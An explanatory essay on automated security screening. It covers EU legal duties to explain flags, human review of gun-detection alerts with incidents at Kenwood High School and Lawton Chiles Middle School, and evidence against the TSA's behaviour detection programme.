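The person flagged does not have to be told the criteria at the administrative stage, but must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The person must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

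The judgment's implications for deep learning in general are less clear. Much screening software changes only when the supplier issues a new version. The ban on self-modifying systems does not obviously cover such software, but the objection to opacity does. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, calls the passage ambiguous and reads it as allowing machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. A related analysis on the site also describes the scope of the ban as debatable, but the demand for meaningful human intervention as clear. The Court was interpreting one directive on booking data, so its ruling does not bind a stadium that scans bags, but it is useful as a guide to how European judges may treat other flags that nobody can explain.

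### How much explanation the law requires

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. Yet the information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good, so the reason she received apparently did not match what the software had done.

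The Court held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles someone in CK's position to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. In the terms used here, the reason must be faithful. It must also be intelligible, so a company cannot satisfy the law by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. Nor can it use the system's complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation.

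The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. At a security door, the equivalent would be "the scanner would not have flagged you without the laptop". A guard can check this by repeating the pass without the laptop, as in a seeded test. One repeat pass is weak evidence, because the visitor may also walk differently, but several would be more convincing. Guards could therefore give some visitors a useful reason even if nobody understands the scanner's model. This would not meet Rudin's standard, because the auditor still wouldn't know what about the laptop raised the score, or which other laptops would do the same.

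Under the judgment, a company that considers the explanation a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

This right applies when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. A short bag check by a guard will rarely qualify. But an operator might not avoid the rule by having an employee approve every flag. RPC's *CJEU rules on what constitutes “automated decision-making” under the GDPR* explains that, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as a decision in itself because it determined whether a bank would grant a loan. A shop whose guards eject everyone the software flags is in a similar position, although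 a court would still have to decide whether being ejected is a significant enough effect.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The main duties in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain other EU laws cover and that needs an outside assessment before sale. The table applies these rules to the main kinds of screening. Its entries are general, so an operator would need legal advice on a particular product.

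| Screening system | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Face matching against a watchlist | High-risk; the Act also bans most live use by police in public places |
| Software that infers emotions or intentions from faces, voices or movements | High-risk where the law permits it |
| Software that public authorities use to assess the security risk of people entering the EU | High-risk |
| Airport baggage and body scanners | Mainly under aviation security law; few of the Act's own provisions apply |
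| Weapons scanners at schools, hospitals and stadiums | Usually outside the high-risk class |
| Cameras that detect visible guns | Usually outside the high-risk class |
| Cameras that detect simple movements, such as entry through a closed gate | Usually outside the high-risk class |

Airports are covered by separate rules. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirm that only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk systems under a listed group of product laws, which includes the law on aviation security. Article 102 instead directs the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules for airport security equipment. Any duty for airports to keep logs or explain flags would come from those rules.

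School and stadium scanners are not automatically high-risk under the Act, even though their whole purpose is safety. The amendments define a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. To be high-risk, a scanner that meets this definition must also fall under one of the listed product laws and need an outside assessment. Under the amendments, an assessment required only because of radio spectrum or electromagnetic interference does not count, so a scanner's radio parts will not make it high-risk. A pupil flagged by a weapons scanner would therefore usually have fewer rights under the Act than a shopper flagged by face-matching software.

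### Logs, oversight and the right to an explanation

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For face matching, the log must show when each use started and ended, which database the software searched, which images produced a match, and who verified the result. Suppliers and operators must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. These records would help an auditor reconstruct what happened after a flag, but they need not show why the software matched two faces or include images of people it failed to match.

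Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires operators to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Two such people must separately confirm a face match before the operator acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities.

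Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an operator uses the output of most Annex III systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the right in the Dun & Bradstreet case, this one can apply when a human makes the final decision. However, the operator has to explain only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A shop might tell a customer that it asked her to leave because the software matched her face with a stored photograph and two employees agreed with the match. She could contest that explanation, but an auditor could not learn from it what caused the match.

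Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act to postpone them after technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems fell behind schedule. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including face matching, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It is less clear whether Article 86 is also postponed, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk.

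Operators should also check what the amended Act requires of equipment they already own. The original version generally exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. It set an August 2030 compliance deadline for systems intended for public authorities. An operator that wants logs and explanations before the Act requires them will need to write them into its contract with the supplier.

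### Whether human guards give better reasons

Guards have long stopped people because something "looked wrong", and many could not say what. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, possibly because they overestimate how well people can explain themselves. They review evidence that much human decision-making is also opaque, though they still consider transparency important.

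Experiments suggest that such a double standard exists. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) report three in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports the researchers' explanation that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This may explain the demand for reasons, but it doesn't show that the demand is mistaken.

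Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the double standard argument, which has two premises. The first is that opaque software is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker. The second is that, if so, nobody has grounds to demand more transparency from the software. Both premises are doubtful in security screening.

An auditor can run the same image through the software again with one object removed. The auditor cannot rerun a guard's decision, but can question the guard and compare the answers with video of what the guard could see. If a guard claims to have noticed a bulge in a coat, video showing no coat would contradict the claim.

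Even if guards and software were equally opaque, the operator could ask more of both. The operator also has a reason to be stricter with software, because a guard's bad habit affects visitors at one door, while a fault in a popular product affects every building that uses it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also argue that some situations justify a higher standard of transparency for algorithms.

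Zerilli and colleagues are right that the fair comparison is with real guards. An operator could make this comparison by asking guards to write down their reason before each search, then checking a sample of those reasons against the video. If the guards' reasons are vague or wrong, replacing the scanner with more guards will not give visitors better explanations.

### What a readable model might cost

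The other reply is that a readable model may miss more threats. Rudin denies that accuracy and readability generally conflict, and she has good evidence for some kinds of data. In one of her examples, a few rules about age and criminal history predicted rearrest about as accurately as a secret commercial product. But a list of rules about thousands of pixels or magnetic readings would be no easier to follow than a neural network, because a single pixel or reading, unlike age or criminal history, means nothing to a reader.

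Rudin's approach to images is to have the model compare recognisable parts. *This Looks Like That* (2019), by Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, describes a network that identifies a bird's species by matching parts of a photograph, such as the head or wing, with parts of training photographs. The network displays the matches as its reason. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. That is encouraging, but a bird photograph usually shows one bird in plain view, while a baggage X-ray shows many overlapping objects.

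Direct evidence from security screening is scarce. Published tests usually compare unreadable models with one another, and the detection rates that suppliers report are not comparable. Older equipment offers some indirect evidence. A conventional metal detector is fairly readable, because it sounds an alarm when metal disturbs its field by more than a set amount. It is still imprecise, because it also reacts to keys and belts, which is why visitors have to empty their pockets.

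A screening system can be partly readable. To detect explosives, some baggage scanners estimate physical properties of a material, such as its density, and software compares the estimates with the properties of known explosives. An examiner can check a density estimate against a known sample even if the rest of the method is secret, but no comparable measurement defines a knife or a gun.

A small loss of detection could still matter. If a readable scanner in the earlier stadium example detected 87% of armed visitors instead of 90%, it would miss about one more armed visitor every seven event days. But if its reasons helped the operator fix causes of false alarms, and the false alarm rate fell from 5% to 4%, guards would search about 100 fewer harmless people each day. These figures are invented, and an operator would need real ones before choosing.

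The operator would need about 1,800 independent trials for each scanner to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 87% at the usual 5% significance level. Baggage software is easier to compare, because both programs can process the same stored images and the auditor can concentrate on the threats that only one of them flags.

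## The view that human review of each flag is the safeguard

Suppliers of gun-detection cameras offer schools a person who looks at each flag before anyone acts on it, but rarely a model that people can interpret. On this view, the software only flags images for a trained reviewer, who makes the decision. The lack of an explanation matters little because the reviewer can look at the picture and see whether someone is holding a gun.

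School districts describe the arrangement the same way. Before Montgomery County, Maryland, began a trial of VOLT AI's camera software in 2026, its safety chief wrote to families that the product "does not make decisions or take action on its own", according to The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools*. Omnilert, a competitor of VOLT AI, announced that the head of school safety in nearby Charles County had listed human verification among his reasons for choosing its product.

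There are practical and legal reasons to rely on human review. A reviewer may have information that the software lacks, such as that the drama club is rehearsing with prop rifles. European judges and the EU AI Act also rely on human review, as the previous section described. And an operator with reviewers can set the sensitivity higher, because the reviewers will remove many of the extra false alarms.

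The argument is strongest where the reviewer can recognise the threat by eye, such as a rifle on camera. It is weaker for walk-through scanners and behaviour flags, which give the reviewer much less to check.

### From camera image to police call

When gun-detection software raises a flag, it sends out a still image, often enlarged around the suspected gun, and sometimes a short video clip.

Who reviews a flag first depends on the contract. Omnilert's customers can have flags sent to the supplier's monitoring centre or to their own security staff. ZeroEyes staffs its remote centre with military and police veterans, who alert the police and the school's security team directly (ZeroEyes, 2026). In Baltimore County, Maryland, staff in the school district's safety department either validate a flag and call the police or cancel it, in which case nobody should do anything further.

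Omnilert advertises that its staff can verify a gun "in as little as three seconds", and that the system can start a response two seconds later, which may include sending police and locking doors. The product is designed to be fast because a delay during a shooting could lead to more deaths. But three seconds is only long enough to recognise a rifle in a clear picture. A reviewer who is unsure needs time to replay the previous minute, look at another camera or telephone the school. An auditor should find out which of these steps reviewers can take, and how often they take them.

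### What a second look does to the error rates

Suppose a district's cameras raise 5,000 flags in a year and reviewers cancel 99% of them, so the police receive 50 calls instead of 5,000. Suppose also that someone carries a visible gun past the cameras five times that year, the software flags four of the guns, and reviewers alert the police to 90% of the real guns they see.

| | Real guns | Harmless objects | Total |
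|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 4 | 4,996 | 5,000 |
| Passed on to the police | 3.6 | 46.4 | 50 |

Review raises precision from 0.08% to about 7%. That is a ninetyfold improvement, though more than nine in ten police calls are still false alarms. Detection gets worse:

overall detection rate = software's detection rate × share of flagged threats that reviewers pass on

If the software flags 80% of guns and reviewers confirm 90% of those, together they catch 72% (80% × 90%). Reviewers cannot catch the guns the software misses, because they see only what it flags, and they may dismiss some of the guns it does flag.

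Supporters can argue that human review justifies a higher sensitivity setting, but the benefit depends on how accurate reviewers remain as flags increase. Suppose the higher setting raises the software's detection rate from 80% to 95% but triples the number of flags to 15,000. If reviewers still pass on 90% of the real guns the software flags, the overall detection rate rises to 85.5%, above the 80% the software achieved alone at the lower setting. But if the extra work tires them and they pass on only 75%, the overall rate is 71%, slightly below the 72% achieved with review at the lower setting.

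False alarm rates can't simply be multiplied, because the harmless images that reach the reviewer are the ones the software wrongly flagged. Perhaps the light was poor or a hand hid part of the object, and the same defects can mislead a person. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1 harmless image in 10,000, and a reviewer looking at ordinary images wrongly sees a gun in 1 in 1,000. If the errors were independent, only 1 harmless image in 10 million would be wrongly flagged and then confirmed. But if the reviewer wrongly confirms 1 in 20 of the harmless images the software flags, the combined rate is 1 in 200,000, fifty times higher.

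For real guns, the overlap raises reviewers' scores on flagged images, because the guns that the software flags tend to be clearly visible ones that people also find easy to recognise. A reviewer might therefore score lower on a random mixture of gun images than on flagged ones. In both cases the remedy is to test reviewers on images that the software has flagged. An operator can also reduce the overlap by giving reviewers information that the software didn't have, such as a view from a second camera.

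*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports figures from Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education that resemble the example. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the flags that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police, which means fewer than 4 in every 10,000 initial flags needed the police. These figures measure how much work reviewers save, but not how often the reviewers were right.

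### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, had been eating a bag of Doritos and was waiting outside with friends for a lift home after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun, although the supplier and the inspector general later gave different accounts of what triggered the flag. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes what happened next.

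| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the flag for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's head of school safety, a school safety manager and a safe schools facilitator from the police department review the flag and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the flag to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours. |
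| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Allen told WMAR, a Baltimore television station, that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him. Four students sued Omnilert, the district and others in November 2026, according to *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026).

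The district's reviewers correctly rejected the flag within two minutes, but the principal acted on it eleven minutes later. According to Matthews, monitoring staff at Omnilert, the supplier, had already reviewed the image and apparently still passed it on to the district.

The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, describes the findings of the inspector general's November 2025 report on the incident. The principal received the flag as a text message, opened the video link, and paused the video to enlarge the image. The cancellation arrived as a separate text message, and the report found that a person zooming in on a phone could overlook it. The principal noticed it only after trying to reach the district's safety staff and speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

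Fifteen people received the flag, five from the school system and ten from the police. The district says administrators outside its safety department get these notifications only "for awareness". But a principal who receives a picture of a possible gunman at the school will find it hard to do nothing, especially if nobody answers the phone.

Sending every flag to many people creates a risk even if everyone is careful. Suppose twelve people outside the review receive every flag, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistakenly calling the police about any given flag that reviewers have cancelled. Over the 4,950 cancelled flags in the earlier example, the district should expect about six mistaken calls, none of which better reviewers would prevent.

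Staff told investigators that principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the district switched the system on. The inspector general couldn't verify this because nobody produced attendance logs. The report found that the district had held only a few meetings about the system and had given no individual training. It also warned that once the police are involved, the district loses control of the notifications.

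The inspector general made three main recommendations:

- The district's safety department should review how many people receive flags.
- Staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees a flag in the same format.
- The district should train its executive staff and the county police twice a year on what to do with a flag.

The district said that it would adopt the recommendations and that the report confirmed its own review. It had already retrained administrators and its police partners that November, and had reminded the officers assigned to schools of the after-hours procedure. These steps address the principal's mistake, but they depend on people remembering a rule in a frightening moment. The app will help most if it shows the cancellation on the enlarged image, where anyone studying the picture will see it.

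The report also found that the software had shown no bias, because it detects objects and does not use race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The software's design is irrelevant to that question. An operator could begin to answer it by checking, across many incidents, whether staff escalate cancelled flags more often for some groups of pupils than for others.

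### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

At Kenwood, the process failed after the review. Seven weeks later, the supplier's reviewers forwarded a false alarm from a middle school in Oviedo, Florida.

On 9 December 2025 ZeroEyes' software flagged a figure in a school corridor. The company's reviewers sent the flag to the police, who received a description of a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon like a shouldered rifle. The school went into lockdown, and an officer began searching classrooms. Dispatchers then told the officer that a closer look at the image suggested the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer found a student with a clarinet in the band room, where pupils were hiding, dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025).

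ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told the newspaper that neither the company nor the school thought it had made an error, and that sending the police was better than not sending them. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) reports that the district superintendent also said the system had worked as intended. The police report partly supports this view, because the student was wearing a tactical vest as well as camouflage. A parent complained that the school's message to families had left out the costume, which made the flag seem less reasonable than it was.

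The disagreement is partly about the reviewer's job. The reviewer was wrong if the job is to decide whether the object is a gun, but the decision is defensible if the job is to decide whether the picture is alarming enough to send police. Operators should specify the standard in writing, because the second one will produce more police calls and because the reviewers' measured error rate depends on which one an auditor applies. In an audit, the clarinet is a false alarm under either standard, since no gun was present.

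Alaimo also said that school and police officials want an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". That preference is reasonable for people who fear a massacre, but it weakens the claim that review protects pupils from the software's mistakes, because reviewers who follow it will cancel only the flags that are obviously wrong. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union expects time pressure to have the same effect. He told the Post that a person who gets a computer alert about a gun, and is told that seconds matter, will err towards calling it a weapon. His claim is plausible, but he offered it as an opinion, not an experimental finding.

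Reviewers in a distant centre also didn't know that pupils had come to school in costume, as everyone in the building did. School staff may recognise the student, the uniform or the instrument, while the supplier's reviewers see more flags and have more practice identifying guns. An operator could draw on both groups by having the supplier phone the school whenever its reviewers are unsure, though each call would add a delay.

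Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the district, which pays $250,000 for the service, called it an effective deterrent but gave no figures on confirmed threats or misidentified objects. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how typical the clarinet incident was.

### Guards who wave people through

The reviewers at a stadium or museum door are usually guards, and they may see hundreds of flags in a shift. S.T.O.P.'s *Stand By Me* reports observations of Evolv walk-through scanners at six sites in New York City: three museums, a performing arts venue, a sports stadium and a bowling alley. The scanners flagged one in four visitors, and up to 54% on rainy days. Guards routinely ignored the flags or made only a cursory check.

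The researchers have strong views about the product. S.T.O.P., the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, sues and campaigns against what it considers excessive surveillance. In announcing the study, S.T.O.P. (2024) quoted its research director calling the technology "a scam". Its partner, the trade publication IPVM, handled the engineering analysis and survey method and has criticised Evolv for years. These views don't make the counts wrong, but an operator should repeat the counts at its own doors before relying on them.

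Other counts are much lower. New York's police reported 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, or about 4%, during a trial of Evolv scanners in the subway, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Mondo Stadia's *Bank of America Stadium Reports Efficient Game-Day Operations Using Evolv Technology* (2026) gives the supplier's figure for a stadium in North Carolina, where 7 in 100 fans set off the scanner over four years. Visitors' belongings and the scanners' sensitivity settings could account for much of the difference, so another venue can't use either the campaigners' figure or the supplier's to predict its own rate.

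S.T.O.P.'s claim that none of the flagged visitors had a weapon goes further than its evidence. Almost all of them were very likely unarmed, but if guards ignored many flags and barely checked others, they could not have known how many flagged visitors had weapons.

The workload helps to explain the guards' behaviour. If a scanner flags a quarter of 10,000 visitors and a proper bag check takes 30 seconds, the checks take about 21 hours of guards' time. If everyone arrives within two hours, at least ten guards must do nothing else. At the subway trial's flag rate, checking the same crowd would take less than four hours of guards' time. A venue with too few guards for its flag rate will have queues or stop checking properly, and visitors and managers notice a queue sooner than they notice poor checks. Even if the guards stop checking properly, the venue can still say that a person reviews every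 flag.

### Experiments on reviewers

Incidents show that human review can fail, but measuring how often and under what conditions it fails requires controlled experiments. The most relevant experiments come from research on visual search and from airports.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did. Volunteers who rarely found a tool became quicker to decide that none was there.

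Trained staff have the same difficulty. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 new American airport officers on simulated bags. The officers detected a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. They also did better in a round with few threats if it came straight after a round with many threats and feedback on each answer. This supports the practice of adding false threats to the images airport reviewers see.

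In the invented school district, only 4 of 5,000 flags showed a real gun, so guns were far rarer among the flags than tools were among the pictures in the first experiment. The 30% miss rate doesn't transfer directly, because a reviewer at a monitoring centre looks at one enlarged object rather than a cluttered picture. Still, the experiments suggest that reviewers will come to cancel flags too readily, whereas Marlow expects them to confirm too readily. Both tendencies could exist, and which is stronger probably depends on the reviewers' instructions, their workload and how their employer treats each kind of mistake. A high cancellation rate doesn't show whether reviewers cancel too readily, since a careful reviewer and a bored one could both cancel 99% of flags.

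*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler et al., 2018) tested working reviewers at two international airports with software that detects explosives. In one condition, the software marked suspicious material and the reviewer decided whether to clear the bag. In another, the software's decision was final. The second arrangement detected more explosives but also raised slightly more false alarms. Reviewers who could overrule the software were evidently clearing some bags that it had correctly flagged.

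This result counts against the view that adding a person always makes screening safer, but it doesn't show that the software should always have the last word. Most people can recognise a handgun in a clear photograph, but bare explosive material can look like any other block of material on an X-ray, so the reviewer had little basis for disagreeing with the software. In the same study, experienced reviewers were already good at spotting complete bombs without help, and the software mainly improved their detection of bare explosives. It helped reviewers with less than a year in the job detect both. Where people can't recognise a threat by looking, a flag should lead to a search or a chemical test instead of a second opinion on the same image.

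*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with software did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the software, and to worsen results when the software was better. An operator therefore needs to know how well its reviewers would do without the software before it can expect them to improve on it.

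Explanations may not help reviewers decide when to overrule a flag. The pooled experiments found no significant overall benefit from them, and *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) offers a possible reason. In that study, people used software to help them judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the software's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The participants weren't security reviewers, and a box around a suspected gun is simpler than the explanations they saw. But a persuasive box could still make reviewers confirm more false alarms, which is a good reason to compare reviewers with and without the boxes, as suggested earlier.

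### What an operator has to measure

Human reviewers are good at dismissing false alarms they can recognise at a glance, such as an umbrella in good light. They are poor at catching errors caused by a bad image, and they cannot catch a threat that the software never flagged. To find out how well its own reviewers perform, an operator needs evidence about the software, the reviewers and the messages sent after a decision.

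Seeded tests measure the software's detection rate, as described earlier. To test the reviewers, the operator can record inert test guns and harmless objects on its own cameras and mix the clips that the software flags into the ordinary queue. The reviewers shouldn't know which clips are tests, and a supervisor must be able to stop a confirmed test before anyone calls the police. If reviewers confirm all of 59 independent test guns, the operator can claim that they wrongly cancel fewer than 5% of flagged guns. The harmless clips show how often reviewers confirm a false alarm. The tests should continue at busy times and at the end of shifts, and include dim and partly blocked images.

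Checking old cancellations is a weaker substitute. Suppose one of 4,950 cancelled flags was for a real gun. An auditor who re-examined 300 of them at random would have only a 6% chance of finding it in the sample. Re-examination is more useful for finding careless habits. If a second reviewer judges the same images without seeing the first decisions, the auditor can compare the two sets to see how much the outcome depends on who was on duty.

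The operator should also time each decision and compare the number of flags with the number of staff on shift. At a door, an observer can count how many flagged visitors the guards search. A guard who marks every flag "clear" in the log may have searched each visitor thoroughly or waved them through, so the auditor should compare a sample of entries with video.

The incident at Kenwood suggests a test that few operators would otherwise think to run. Staff can raise a test flag, cancel it, and ask every recipient a few minutes later whether it is still active. Anyone who says yes, or who hasn't seen the cancellation, could have made the same call as the principal at Kenwood. The police should take part too, so the operator can learn whether an officer who receives a report would check with the district's safety staff before sending armed colleagues to a school.

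## The view that behaviour screening should not be used until it is validated

A reviewer can tell from an image whether it shows a gun, but not whether someone intends to hurt people. Some critics therefore want operators to refuse behaviour screening until someone has validated its flags. How much this would rule out depends on the product, because suppliers call two quite different things "behaviour detection".

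### Events and intentions

Some software flags an event that anyone could see, such as a person on railway tracks, an unattended bag, or more than a set number of people per square metre. Vendors claim that other software can infer what a person feels or intends from their movements, face or voice.

An operator can measure how well software detects events. A reviewer can replay the video to see whether, for example, somebody was on the tracks, and the operator can then calculate precision, the share of flags that were correct. Staff can also stage events in a seeded test to find the detection rate.

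Neither method works well for intentions. If guards stop a man because he seemed hostile and find nothing on him, he may have been harmless, or he may have had a plan that no search could reveal. If they find drugs, they still don't know whether he was hostile. Staging doesn't help much either, because an actor told to look suspicious will do what he thinks suspicious people do.

Operators who can't count hostile people tend to count arrests instead, which can make a worthless system look good. Suppose that 1 in 100 people at a station is carrying drugs or is wanted by the police, and that software flags 500 of 10,000 passengers purely at random. Officers search and question all 500 and make about five arrests. They make none among the other 9,500 because they never check them. The software has therefore flagged every known offender. Officers could show that it had contributed nothing only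 by checking another 500 people chosen at random, which would also lead to about five arrests.

Some flags imply an intention as well as describing an event. In a trial at Willesden Green station, the London Underground's software flagged children for fare evasion when they followed their parents through the gate. It had correctly detected two people going through together, but the children were not evading fares.

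Shop cameras raise the same difficulty. AFP's *L'Assemblée approuve les caméras algorithmiques dans les commerces contre le vol* describes French software that alerts the shopkeeper when, for example, a customer slips a product into a bag. A bill that the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, passed in February 2026 would have let shops use software to flag predetermined events that might "reveal" a risk of theft. The customer may intend to pay, and the shop can find out by seeing whether she does so at the till. If staff confront her before she gets there, nobody will know whether the flag was right. To measure how often the flags are right, a shop has to let some flagged customers reach the till before staff confront them.

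### What critics and defenders want

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, considers cameras that flag behaviour dangerous as well as unproven. In *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), it raises objections that better error rates would not answer. It accuses politicians of a strategy of small steps. Parliament authorised the cameras in 2023 as an experiment for the Paris Olympics and has since extended the experiment twice, which the group says has prevented a real public debate. The group also complains that officials interpret the security risk required for using the cameras very broadly, since Taylor Swift concerts and football matches have qualified.

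Other critics object mainly to how well the software works. According to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*, Senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie told the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, that it did not work for crowd movements or weapons and gave uneven results for abandoned objects. She might accept a system that performed better, but La Quadrature probably would not.

Nuñez called the software indispensable and said it merely helps people who watch many screens by alerting them when something abnormal happens. The French national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, which supports his point about the workload. In AFP's *Vidéosurveillance et IA, sujet de discorde politique à Aulnay-Sous-Bois*, a mayor with 550 cameras in his town makes a similar case for bringing back software he tried between 2021 and 2023. A Paris pharmacist who pays €200 a month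 for shop software told AFP that it saves her the cost of a guard and €4,000 a year in stolen goods, though she can only estimate how much people would otherwise have stolen.

The defenders' argument is good when the system flags events. If nobody would otherwise have watched the screen, an imperfect prompt is an improvement, and the reviewer can dismiss a wrong one in seconds. The argument is much weaker when the system flags intentions, because the reviewer has no way to recognise a wrong flag and may have to stop and question the person.

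### The American airport programme

The best-documented attempt to find dangerous people by their behaviour used officers rather than software. The TSA began deploying behaviour detection officers nationwide in 2007 under a programme called SPOT. By 2012 it had about 3,000 of them at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million.

Like automated screening, the process used a score and a threshold. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) describes how officers watched passengers in the queue, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers with enough points had to go through a search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. If their score then reached a higher threshold, or the search turned up something like a forged document, the officers called the police.

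GAO found in 2010 that the TSA had deployed its behaviour detection programme without first validating the programme's scientific basis. In 2008 the National Academy of Sciences had reported that scientists did not agree on whether behaviour detection could reliably help against terrorism. The Academy found no scientific support for linking behaviour to a state of mind as complex as terrorist intent.

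For the 2013 audit, GAO examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies of lie detection. Observers identified deception correctly 54% of the time, which is little better than guessing. Suppose that airport officers flag 54% of passengers with hostile intent and 46% of everyone else. If one passenger in a million has such intent, about 1 in 850,000 flagged passengers would have it. One of the reviews also found that people move their hands and feet less when they lie, although most people believe the opposite.

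A small study of a similar programme in another country suggested that observers might be responding to passengers' physical attributes instead. Security staff were more likely to refer passengers for further questioning if they had been chosen for their behaviour than if they had been chosen at random. But the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers chosen for their behaviour with others who had similar physical attributes. They concluded that the higher referral rate owed more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

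### The comparison with random selection

The TSA's parent department, Homeland Security (DHS), published its own validation study in April 2011. One part compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had picked for their behaviour with 71,589 picked at random, at 43 airports over 11 months. A passenger counted as high-risk if, for example, officers found forged documents or serious prohibited items, or the police made an arrest. Selection using SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely to find a high-risk passenger than random selection, depending on which outcome was measured.

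The TSA was right to use a random comparison group, but GAO found that it had not treated the two groups alike. Passengers picked for their behaviour entered the search stage with the points that had got them picked, while those picked at random entered with few or none. Both groups had to reach the same total before officers called the police over their behaviour. The randomly picked passengers were therefore much less likely to meet a police officer, which reduced their chance of being arrested. Everyone arrested from the random group had forged documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, whereas most of those arrested from the other group had neither and were held for matters such as outstanding warrants or public drunkenness.

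The officers also knew how each passenger had been selected, so they may have searched the randomly picked ones less carefully. Some passengers in the random group weren't chosen at random. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind and picked the passenger at that place in the queue. At others, managers excluded types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search. The TSA also collected 61% of the random data but only 33% of the behaviour data in three summer months, and the mix of passengers changes through the year.

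DHS's contractor had tried to prevent some of this by training officers to screen both groups identically. One of the study's outside advisers suggested that having some officers select passengers and others screen them would be a better safeguard. GAO proposed that officers call the police for either group only when they found a serious prohibited or illegal item.

Another part of the DHS study tested 41 individual signs for links to high-risk outcomes and reported links for 14. But the database let officers enter only eight signs per passenger, although they had learned to look for 94, and GAO judged the data too unreliable for this kind of analysis. The records also covered only passengers officers had already picked, so they could not show how common the signs were among everyone else.

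### Whether officers saw the same signs

A sign is of little use if two officers watching the same passenger disagree about whether it is present. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that colleagues could interpret some signs differently. The number of passengers each officer picked ranged from none to 26 per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of 2,199 officers had no part in picking anyone in two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO tested. The TSA suggested that differences in airports' passengers, airlines and police might explain this, but it could not supply comparable data to test the idea. Ten years after it began testing the programme, the TSA had not measured agreement between officers.

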